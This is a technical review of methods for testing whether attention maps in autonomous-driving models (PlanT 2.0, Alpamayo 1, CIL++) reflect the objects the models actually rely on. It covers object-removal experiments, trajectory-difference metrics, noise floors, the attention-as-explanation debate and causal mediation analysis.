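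Repeating the experiment is useful even with a careful paired design. Zheng and colleagues gave each altered run and its baseline the same observations and starting noise, but removing the content of the start token raised a robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one execution and by 6.0 in another. When they ran the same unaltered model twice, the outcome differed on 7% to 11% of trials because some graphics processor arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. Such small differences can build up while a robot or car is moving. They should matter less for a single pass over a still scene, although a VLA model that samples its text or trajectory needs several seeds per scene, with the results averaged before the scenes are compared.

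Any pictures should also be chosen by a rule, since readers can't tell whether hand-picked examples like Waymo's are typical. Showing the scenes at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of $D_k$ would illustrate a poor, an ordinary and a good result without taking more space.

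## Measuring whether the driving changed

The analyst should measure the driving on the same scene pairs as the attention, and preferably in the same runs. Otherwise, as with the two Waymo networks, nobody can check whether the driving changed when attention did. If each run supplies both the attention weights and the plan, the analyst can see for each pair whether attention, the driving, or both changed. This needs no extra runs, because the model computes the weights while producing the plan.

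The two runs should also share a random seed. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed the seed of the DiffusionDrive planner so that each pair of plans started from the same noise.

### From a "go" score to a distance between plans

The simplest driving effect is a change in a yes-or-no decision. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used this kind of change to find the road user that makes a human driver stop. They trained a network on Honda's recordings of everyday driving to classify about a second of video as "stop" or "go". When the driver had stopped, they reran the network with each detected vehicle or pedestrian removed in turn. They did this by having the network ignore the object's pixels and leave its features out of the calculation, not by repainting the video. The object whose removal gave the highest "go" score was the predicted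 cause of the stop.

In congestion, this method scored 81.0% for agreement with human annotators, compared with 8.9% for choosing the object with the most attention. For crossing pedestrians, the scores were much closer, at 27.0% and 21.2%. The annotators were judging why a human stopped, so a high score doesn't prove that a separate driving model stops for the same reason. Li and colleagues also recognised that cues can be redundant, so removing the car in front might not change "stop" to "go" if the light is red.

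A go score can't show how much the driving changed. For a model that plans a trajectory, the analyst can compare the planned speeds $v$ and $v'$ in the original and edited scenes, and the positions $p_t$ and $p'_t$ at each of $T$ steps:

$$\Delta v = |v' - v|, \qquad \mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p'_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p'_T - p_T\rVert$$

The last quantity, the final displacement error (FDE), is the distance between the two end points.

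If deleting a car raises the planned speed on a straight road from 8 to 10 m/s, the two plans move apart by 2 metres every second. Over 2.5 seconds, the FDE is 5 metres and the ADE about 2.5 metres. Over the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans, the same change gives an FDE of 12.8 metres and an ADE of about 6.4 metres. Results for models with different planning horizons are therefore comparable only if the analyst cuts all the plans to the same length, as Yang and colleagues did at 2.5 seconds.

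The choice of points to average also matters. PlanT 2.0's path points don't depend on speed, so if the model brakes without changing course, the ADE between the two paths is zero. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez therefore measured its path and speed separately, taking the speed from the third and fourth waypoints.

### A change in the plan is not an error

The word "error" in the names of ADE and FDE is misleading here, because researchers normally use these metrics to compare a plan with what a human driver did. Manalu and colleagues state that when the same formulas compare two plans by the same model, they measure change, not planning error.

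A change in error can't replace this measurement. If a plan moves from one metre left of the human's path to one metre right of it, the error stays the same although the plan has moved two metres. The human's path may also be the wrong standard for the edited scene. If the driver stopped for a car and the edit deletes that car, driving on is correct but increases the error.

*CausalAgents* (2022) removed road users from the input of traffic-forecasting models and found that this often reduced the error, whether or not the road users were relevant. *What Do They See?* found a similar effect when it removed objects from Alpamayo 1's camera view. For 49.3% of the objects, removal brought the closest of the model's sampled plans nearer to the human's. Among the objects with large effects on the plan, the size of the effect was almost uncorrelated with the change in error (0.03).

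ADE has no sign, so the analyst also needs to record whether the vehicle slowed down or sped up, and whether it moved towards the cue or away from it. Yang and colleagues tested six models on 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the ego vehicle's path, and compared each plan with the model's plan after they deleted the pedestrian. The plan moved appreciably in 121 of the 1,476 cases. The pedestrian's presence led to more clearance in 43 of these and less in 42. An analyst using ADE alone would have counted all of them as responses to the pedestrian.

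Most of the recorded vehicles in that test were stationary, so leaving the plan unchanged was often right. Yang and colleagues therefore also gave the models invented speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. They then looked at the 787 cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. Including the pedestrian both shifted the plan and increased its clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases.

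### What a single plan misses

A plan covers only a few seconds. PlanT 2.0's waypoints reach two seconds ahead, which is 20 metres at 10 m/s. If the stop line is 40 metres away, the plan can't show whether the vehicle will stop there. In a closed-loop run, such as the ChauffeurNet test, the model's own plans move the vehicle, and the run can continue until the vehicle stops or passes the line. The motion history then comes from the model's driving, so a model that only continues a recorded deceleration no longer has the human driver's braking to continue.

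Driving models can score much higher on single plans than on actually driving a route. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns when scored on single plans made from positions on a human's recorded drive. The same models passed only 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, when they had to drive through them in simulators built from real recordings. Small heading errors inside the junction often decided the outcome.

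*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models. The models' displacement from human driving did not reliably predict their closed-loop scores (rank correlation -0.36, p = 0.43). Wang and colleagues point out that in a closed-loop run, errors accumulate, other road users can react, and a controller has to turn the plan into steering and braking.

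The analyst can start the model from the same position in the original and edited scenes and let it drive. Useful measures are whether the vehicle stopped, where it stopped, and how close it came to anything. The attention maps are comparable only at the start, because once the vehicle's position differs between the two runs, the model's views differ for reasons other than the edit.

Closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator and chance, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. A good precaution is to repeat the original run with an edit that does nothing. Gao and colleagues did this and reproduced the stored run exactly, so any difference in their other runs had to come from the intervention. If the repeat differs, the analyst needs several runs of each version.

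### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much the output changes when nothing meaningful in the scene has changed. With the rule-based planner in Autoware, Lusvarghi and colleagues could count any ADE above zero as an effect, because an irrelevant car did not change the plan at all. Learned models rarely have a noise floor of zero. For example, reordering PlanT 2.0's object list or changing a VLA model's random seed can alter the plan.

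Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used their 99th percentiles from reordering the list, 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 metres for the path, as PlanT 2.0's noise floors. They then defined the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

where $\Delta v_o$ and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ are the changes in speed and path when the object is removed. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. Two invented cases, both with an unchanged path, show how this works:

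- Deleting a slow car ahead raises the planned speed from 4 to 10 m/s. The change of 6 m/s gives $R_o = 6/2 = 3$, so the car is relevant.
- Deleting a pedestrian at the kerb raises the planned speed from 8.5 to 10 m/s. The change of 1.5 m/s gives $R_o = 1.5/2 = 0.75$, so the pedestrian is not.

Taking the larger ratio means an object counts as relevant if deleting it strongly affects either the path or the speed. On a two-lane road, the model might overtake the slow car with hardly any change in speed. If deleting the car moves the path by 2.4 metres and changes the speed by only 0.4 m/s, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.2, so the car is still relevant.

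Noise alone will occasionally exceed a floor. If 1% of irrelevant removals exceed each of the two floors, up to 2% will exceed at least one. In a scene with ten irrelevant objects and noise that is independent across removals, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 18%.

### What a coarse floor hides

The pedestrian in the second case may well have mattered. Slowing from 10 to 8.5 m/s near someone at the kerb is sensible driving, and in a closed-loop run several such reductions could add up to a stop. A ratio below 1 only means that the test can't distinguish the effect from noise.

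The path floor is even coarser compared with ordinary driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced Alpamayo 1 under its original name, defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset that gives an obstacle more room without crossing a lane line. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has about 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so no in-lane nudge can shift its path by an average of 1.5 metres. Averaging can also hide a larger swerve. Moving the last 5 of 20 path points by 3 metres gives an ADE of only 0.75 metres.

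The LaWanle experiments suggest that changes well below this floor can determine whether a turn succeeds. Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The median rotation was 0.7 degrees in one simulator and 1.8 degrees in another. With these corrections, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction. Rotating PlanT 2.0's 20-metre path by 1.8 degrees would give an ADE of about 0.33 metres, less than a quarter of the floor. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiments corrected a series of plans, but a single-plan test with this floor would have missed each correction.

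The analyst can lower the noise floor by averaging. With PlanT 2.0, the analyst runs both versions of a scene under the same 25 random orders of the remaining objects and averages the differences. If the variation between orders is independent, averaging reduces it to about a fifth. The noise floor for these averages must also be calculated from averages of 25 runs.

An object's effect on the plan can also be compared with the effect of blanking all the cameras. Manalu and colleagues measured this for each model and found that Alpamayo 1's plan moved by about 3.2 metres of ADE. An object that moves that plan by 0.3 metres has about a tenth of the effect of losing all the cameras.

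### Removing objects from Alpamayo 1's view

The driving experiment in *What Do They See?* shows how hard such effects are to interpret without a noise floor. Panda and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 on each original scene and on copies that each had one object removed, using three random seeds. They averaged the several plans the model sampled for each image into one trajectory, then measured the distance between the original and edited averages. Their "average deviation" and "final deviation" are therefore the ADE and FDE between two mean plans.

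Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd sample, but it can produce a plan the model would never produce itself. If the car stops behind a parked van in half the samples and drives round it in the other half, the averaged plan does neither.

The results by type of object were as follows, with distances in metres:

| Object removed | Number | Mean average deviation | Range of middle half | Mean final deviation |
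|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 |
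| Other | 66 | 0.403 | 0.130–0.580 | 1.154 |

Much of this is plausible. Buses and trucks rank near the top, and traffic lights have a larger average effect than cars although they cover far less of the image. Most removals barely changed the plan, and only a few changed it much. Removing a car moved the plan by less than 0.4 metres in three quarters of cases, but by 7.8 metres in one.

The most encouraging result is that removing a red light moved the plan by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. A model that uses traffic lights should show this pattern, because a red light calls for a stop and a green one usually lets the vehicle carry on. However, the software that identified colours could classify only 119 of the 531 lights. The measure also has no direction, so it doesn't show whether the vehicle planned to drive on once the red light was gone, which would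 be wrong if a second red light remained in view.

Larger objects also tended to have larger effects. The correlation between an object's area in the image and its average deviation was modest (0.25), but the object with the largest effect in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the object with the second-largest effect. Large objects are often close, so they may matter more to the driving. Removing them also leaves a larger hole for the image editor to fill, and the model may have reacted to the filled-in area.

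### Signs that noise was a large part of the result

Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by their effect, and the rankings changed from one seed to another. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. An object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. In a scene with 15 objects, three random rankings would vary by about 7.5 places, so the real rankings contain some information but also a lot of noise.

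Panda and colleagues took this instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be true, but varying the seed can't establish it, because all three runs used the same images with the same cues. The more direct explanation is that random sampling changed the plans about as much as many of the removals did. Panda and colleagues could have measured the effect of sampling by comparing plans for the same original image under different seeds, but they report no such comparison.

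Fire hydrants should rarely affect the driving, yet removing one moved the plan by half a metre on average, more than removing a traffic light did. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect of any object. With only 17 hydrants and such a wide spread of results, the hydrants' exact place in the table means little, but their average effect still makes it hard to treat a similar average for traffic lights as evidence of good driving.

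Panda and colleagues also report no control edits on empty patches of road or background. Other studies show that such a control is practical. Yang and colleagues pasted repaired patches onto empty road and estimated that the repairs accounted for 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. For models that answer questions about photographs, *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) found that repainting empty background shifted the answer about a tenth as much as erasing the object the question was about. These figures suggest that repairs need not account for most of a result, but they come from other models and editing tools, so they can't show how much repairs contributed to Panda and colleagues' results, especially for the largest objects.

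The model was also working with unusual input. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), it normally takes four frames from each of four cameras and 1.6 seconds of the vehicle's motion. NVIDIA says the model was "primarily trained and only tested under this setting". Here it had only one still image, with the other cameras blanked, so it could not see any motion that would show whether a car was stopping or a pedestrian was about to cross. With its usual input, the model may rely on different objects, or rely more on objects in general.

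## Comparing attention with the effect on driving

Thresholds for the measured attention shift and driving effect sort the pairs of scenes into four groups, according to whether attention, driving, both or neither changed. Each group has several possible explanations, so counting the pairs where both changed as successes and the rest as failures could be misleading.

| | Driving changes | Driving stays the same |
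|---|---|---|
| **Attention moves** | The cue affects the driving through the attention weights, or affects the two separately, or a flaw in the edit disturbed both | Another cue calls for the same behaviour, or the model ignores the cue and the softmax just redistributed its weight, or the effect is below the noise floor or beyond the end of the plan |
| **Attention stays the same** | The cue reaches the plan by a route without attention, or the weights pass on different information, or the attention score misses the heads that matter | The model doesn't use the cue here, or another cue makes it redundant, or the edit never reached the model |

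The stop-sign example belongs at the top right. After the analyst deletes the queue, attention moves to the sign and the car still stops, as it should. Deleting the sign as well would show whether the car was stopping for it.

A good model can also appear at the bottom left. Suppose a traffic light on an empty road turns from red to green. The model needs the light's color in both scenes, so it may give the light the same attention weight in each. The information at that position changes, and the car drives on.

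The written prediction should therefore name the expected group for each scene, and the analyst should count how many pairs fall into that group. Published studies have mostly made a simpler comparison, between the attention map of an unedited scene and an independent measure of which objects matter. Their results depend heavily on which measure they use.

### A rule-based driver that sees one vehicle

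The most favourable result for attention comes from the original PlanT. Renz and colleagues used the rule-based expert that PlanT had learned to imitate, which normally checks for collisions with every vehicle around it. While the expert drove, they ran PlanT alongside it and let the expert see only the vehicle that received the most attention from PlanT. If attention picked the wrong vehicle, the expert would fail to brake for the one it needed to avoid.

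They scored the restricted expert's driving as a percentage of the unrestricted expert's, counting both the distance completed and any infractions. For comparison, they chose the visible vehicle in two other ways. One method chose the closest vehicle. The other chose the vehicle whose removal most changed the plan produced by PlanCNN, a convolutional model trained on the same data.

| How the visible vehicle was chosen | Relative driving score |
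|---|---|
| Most attention in PlanT | 96.82 |
| Largest removal effect in PlanCNN | 82.83 |
| Closest to the ego vehicle | 29.13 |

The expert drove almost as well with only PlanT's chosen vehicle in view as with all vehicles in view. Some of the choices were not obvious, such as cars coming up from behind when PlanT was merging. In another scene, it chose a distant car that it would have hit if it hadn't braked over two nearer cars that were pulling away. It also made mistakes, sometimes giving the most attention to a car close behind that didn't matter.

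The expert's score of 96.82 doesn't depend on PlanT's own plans. Even if PlanT's later layers had not used the vehicle with the most attention, the expert would still have seen that vehicle and scored the same. The test shows that PlanT's attention locates the vehicle the expert needs to avoid. This makes it more plausible that PlanT uses the vehicle too, but the test doesn't measure how much PlanT depends on it.

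The table also can't show that attention is a better method than removal, because Renz and colleagues applied the two to different models. PlanCNN may have depended on the wrong vehicles, and removal may have identified them correctly. A fair comparison would apply both methods to PlanT.

### Human importance labels

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They showed 13-second overhead videos of simulated traffic to 188 licensed drivers, who imagined taking over the car when each video ended and drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for. At least five people labelled each of the 409 videos. The researchers counted an object as important if at least three people marked it, counted it as unimportant if at most one did, and ignored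 it if exactly two did.

Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the important objects above the others, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All objects equal | 0.159 |
| Removal effect in another driving model, LAV | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Closeness to the ego vehicle | 0.630 |
| Gupta and colleagues' full method | 0.710 |

The full method combines removal with imagined changes, such as a car braking hard or swerving into the next lane, and ranks pedestrians by distance.

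Attention did worse here than simple closeness, which had done terribly in the restricted-driver test. The results differ because the expert in that test needs to see the one vehicle it is about to hit, while a person lists everything worth watching, which usually includes nearby traffic. Gupta and colleagues think PlanT missed some of these objects because it plans only four waypoints ahead and doesn't account for what other drivers might suddenly do.

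Human labels don't measure the model's dependence either. The annotators never saw the model's plans, and their instructions deliberately included objects that might affect the driving later. A model can rightly leave its plan unchanged for a car that a careful person would watch. The low score for removal illustrates this mismatch. Removal directly measures an effect on planned driving, yet it agreed with the labels less than attention did. However, the removal score came from LAV, which makes its own mistakes, such as planning to slow down in one scene when a truck was deleted.

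Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite both studies as showing that attention can be an accurate guide to safety-related relevance. This is a fair reading of the restricted-driver test, but it somewhat overstates the result of the other study, in which attention performed worse than distance.

### Removing every object from 80,000 scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the model's attention to objects with its dependence on them. They used more than 80,000 simulated scenes from two CARLA towns and removed objects from PlanT 2.0's input, including those up to 50 metres behind the ego vehicle and 100 metres ahead. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the speed or path by more than that output's noise floor. They then checked whether the last-layer, summed and rollout attention scores highlighted the same objects, setting the cut-off at the first drop between adjacent scores larger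 than a ratio $\beta$.

Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted objects that were relevant. The summed score had the best recall and rollout the best precision. They broke down the results for the summed score by type of road:

| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes each way |
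|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall when one object was relevant | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall when two objects were relevant | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision when attention highlighted one object | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision when attention highlighted two objects | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

No single-lane straight scene had two relevant objects. The recall figures use a $\beta$ of 1.1 and the precision figures use a $\beta$ of 2.0, the settings that gave the best overall recall and precision respectively. Raising $\beta$ improved precision but lowered recall, so no single setting gives both sets of figures.

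Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute much of this pattern to the model's tendency to attend to the vehicle directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert that sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of that vehicle. On a single-lane road, that vehicle is usually the only object that could matter. At one intersection, however, the map highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving but not one that was crossing the ego vehicle's path. In a multi-lane scene, two slow cars blocking both lanes forced the ego vehicle to slow down, but the map highlighted only the car in the ego vehicle's lane.

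The paper concludes that attention is a correlational rather than a causal indicator of relevance. The objects that the attention map missed support this fairly well, because removing them changed the plan by more than the noise floor. The low precision is harder to interpret.

### Are the false alarms really false?

Precision depends on how many scenes contain an object whose removal alone would change the plan. In scenes without one, anything the map highlights counts as an error. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez excluded these scenes from the recall figures, but they don't mention excluding them from the precision figures or say what share of scenes they make up.

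That share could make a large difference. Take the scenes where attention highlighted one object. If a fraction $q$ of them contain a relevant object, and attention picks a relevant one in a fraction $p$ of those, then

$$\text{precision} = q \times p + (1-q) \times 0 = qp$$

On single-lane straight roads, precision was 27.9%. Attention would get this score if only 27.9% of the scenes had a relevant object and it found that object every time. If half the scenes had one, attention would have been right in about 56% of them. Recall on these roads was 98.3%, though at a different threshold, which suggests that scenes with no relevant object explain a good part of the low precision. A car ahead that is far away or moving fast doesn't affect the plan, but the attention map may highlight it anyway.

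An attention map that highlights an object when no object affects the driving is still misleading, since a passenger would think the car was reacting to something. But this is a different fault from highlighting the wrong object when another one does affect the driving, and the precision figures combine the two.

Other false alarms could be due to redundant cues, which removing one object at a time can miss. If the ego vehicle is waiting behind two stopped cars and the nearer one is removed, the other still blocks the lane a few metres further on. The nearer car counts as irrelevant unless the planned speed rises by more than 2 m/s, even though that car is an obvious reason for standing still.

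Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could check this by adding each highlighted object that failed the removal test to an empty road by itself, as Lusvarghi and colleagues did with Autoware. They could also remove each one together with each of the other objects in turn. If many of the supposed false alarms changed the plan in these tests, attention would look better than the published precision suggests.

The recall of about 48% for two relevant objects also needs careful interpretation, because the ranking may be better than it suggests. Finding exactly one of the two every time would give 50%, and a $\beta$ of 1.1 makes that outcome likely. For example, if two relevant cars had scores of 0.30 and 0.25 and a parked car had 0.05, the ratio between the first two would be 1.2. This exceeds $\beta$, so the rule would highlight only the first car, even though both relevant cars score far above the parked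 one. A $\beta$ of 2.0 would highlight both, but it would highlight nothing in scenes without such a large drop between scores. Counting how often the two relevant objects had the two highest scores would test the ranking without the threshold.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also found that attention separated relevant from irrelevant objects much less sharply than relevance did. They took scenes where all three scores had found every relevant object, and divided the value for each relevant object by the average for the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for relevance than for attention. This is weak evidence against attention, because irrelevant objects have tiny relevance values by definition.

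A more useful comparison, which the study doesn't include, would be with a rule that always highlights the vehicle ahead. If that rule had similar recall and precision, the attention map would add little to what anyone can see from the road layout. The study also compares removal effects only with the original map, although every removal run produces new attention weights. The removal runs could also fill in the four groups in the table at the start of this section.

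Despite these doubts, attention is a reasonable way to choose which object to delete first. In the study, when only one object affected the plan, the summed score identified it in 85% to 98% of scenes. The analyst still has to delete the object to check whether it affects the plan.

### The dispute in language processing

Researchers in language processing had a similar argument in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read a text in both directions, combine the words through one layer of attention, and then make a judgement, such as whether a film review is positive. They argued that if the attention weights explain the judgement, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different judgement.

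Jain and Wallace tested whether a word's attention matches its effect on the output, and whether changing the attention weights changes the output. Neither held consistently. They first deleted one word at a time, the equivalent of removing objects from a road scene. The rank correlation between a word's attention and the effect of deleting it was about 0.3 for film reviews, and between 0.05 and 0.14 for sorting newsgroup posts. They then changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

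One exception was a network that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. Attention also agreed much better with word importance in networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer. By a gradient-based measure, the correlation for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the usual networks mix information from different words before applying attention, so the weight shown for one word partly reflects others. The Waymo model also mixes information from neighbouring parts of the road before applying attention.

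Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one of several explanations, so finding an alternative doesn't make the original wrong.

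They then trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's examples. For film reviews, one such network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69.

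The ordinary weights did contain useful information, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different attention. The ordinary weights were higher on informative words, even though a network could predict just as well with very different weights.

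"Attention is not not Explanation" uses two controls that would be worth copying in driving research. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the network. In a news classification task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, and the paper concludes that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a driving model drives equally well with equal weights, there is little point in interpreting its attention map. The second control trains several copies of the model from different random starting points. In the diabetes task, the copies' attention varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis. An analyst who sees a driving model's attention move to a stop sign should check whether it also does so in a retrained copy.

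Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but that their results should make researchers cautious about claiming faithful ones. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs but is not a fail-safe indicator.

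### Where the dispute stands now

People who apply these models still often present attention as "an" explanation. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes this as the consensus despite the controversy. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes the same view of a model that predicts which laws apply to a case, but supports it by deleting the sentences that receive the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes.

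Researchers who study the inner workings of networks are stricter about attention maps. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that the maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need testing by intervention. They add that redundancy inside the network also complicates these tests, because removing one of two parts that do the same job may have little effect.

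Newer experiments on language models give more reasons for caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received on average 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% both times. The model's behaviour differed although its average attention to these words hardly changed, as in the bottom-left group of the table.

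In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased four models' attention to punctuation and to words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in two models, seemed to get worse in a third, and showed mixed changes that roughly cancelled out in the fourth. They confirmed the increase in attention only at short range, so the lack of effect at longer distances is less certain. They describe the wider question as contested.

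Much of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "explanation". There is less disagreement about the kind of claim that matters for driving, such as that a car braked because of the stop sign. That is a claim about what the model did, and none of the replies to Jain and Wallace establishes such a claim from attention weights alone.

### Training attention to land on chosen objects

If a model's map is unreadable or highlights the wrong things, its developers can train the attention directly. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, which drives from three cameras and whose maps they found far from readable even when it drove perfectly. For each training image, they made a mask of the nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. They then trained the model on a sum of two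 errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ measures how much the model's steering and acceleration differ from the expert's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ measures how much the last layer's attention differs from the mask. The model needs the masks only during training.

The maps became much clearer and the driving improved. With 4 hours of training data, the share of routes on which the model reached its destination rose from 16% to 65%. With 14 hours, it rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours, it rose only from 70% to 73%, but the car committed fewer infractions.

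The clearer map isn't evidence that the model relies on what it highlights, because the training optimizes the map directly. The mask covers every nearby object of the chosen types, whether or not it affects the driving, so it marks a parked car the same way as one the ego vehicle is about to hit. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment also shows that training can change where a network attends with almost no change in its predictions.

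A counterfactual attention test would be particularly weak here. If someone deletes the cars in front of a stop sign, the correct mask for the new scene omits the cars and keeps the sign. A model that has learned to reproduce the masks will therefore move its attention to the sign and whatever else remains. It could do so even if its driving ignored the sign.

Information can also bypass the highlighted weights through the residual connection, and CIL++ averages the features of all image regions before choosing an action. In one of Porres and colleagues' examples, the versions with and without attention training both braked for a pedestrian, but only the one with attention training had a readable map. The model can evidently respond correctly without one.

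The better driving suggests that the training changed something useful. Perhaps learning to pick out cars, people and lane markings gave the model better features when it had few examples to learn from. The model may well rely on those objects more than before, but the improvement could come from features formed in earlier layers rather than from the displayed attention weights.

Porres and colleagues also tried a method with a stronger guarantee. They multiplied the camera images by a predicted mask, which blanked out everything outside it before the images reached the driving model. The model couldn't use the appearance of a building outside the mask, although it could still ignore a sign inside it. This version reached its destination on 66% of routes, more than the original model but fewer than the one with trained attention.

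Testing whether attention training made the model rely more on objects relevant to driving would require deleting the same objects from the same scenes for the original and trained models, then comparing how much each model's plan changes. If the training worked, deleting a pedestrian in the road should change the trained model's plan more than the original's, and deleting a billboard should change it less. The paper reports no such test.

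## Testing whether attention carries the effect

If deleting a stop sign changes both the attention map and the planned speed, attention may still have played no part in the speed change. In the Waymo model, for instance, the sign could change the map but control braking through the branch that bypasses attention. The two changes would appear together in scene after scene, although neither depended on the other. To find out whether attention carries the effect, the analyst has to vary the scene and the attention weights independently.

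### Total, direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, a doctor would give a patient the drug but hold their aspirin at the amount they would take without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, the doctor would withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug.

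In a driving model, the edit corresponds to the drug and the attention weights to the aspirin. Let $x$ be the original scene, $x'$ the edited one, and $A(x)$ the weights that the model computes for scene $x$. Let $Y(x, a)$ be the planned speed when the model receives scene $x$ but the analyst sets its weights to $a$. An ordinary run gives $Y(x, A(x))$. The three effects are

$$\text{Total} = Y(x', A(x')) - Y(x, A(x))$$

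$$\text{Direct} = Y(x', A(x)) - Y(x, A(x))$$

$$\text{Indirect} = Y(x, A(x')) - Y(x, A(x))$$

A doctor can rarely measure the last two, because the same patient would have to be both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that both are easy to measure in a neural network. They studied gender bias in language models such as GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model rated "he" about 0.14 times as likely as "she". When they changed "nurse" to "man", "he" became about 13 times as likely as "she". They then treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators, and found that a relatively small number carried much of the effect. If driving models are similar, an analyst who swaps all the weights at once should also test the heads separately to find the few that matter.

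### Swapping the weights

Suppose a stop sign is the only reason to brake, and the analyst deletes it. The model has one attention layer over a grid. These are invented speeds for the four combinations of scene and weights:

| Invented planned speed | Weights from the original scene | Weights from the edited scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign present** | 2 m/s | 7 m/s |
| **Sign absent** | 4 m/s | 10 m/s |

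The total effect is 10 − 2 = 8 m/s. Running the edited scene with the original weights gives 4 m/s, so the direct effect is 2 m/s. Running the original scene with the edited weights gives 7 m/s, so the indirect effect, the part that attention carries, is 5 m/s.

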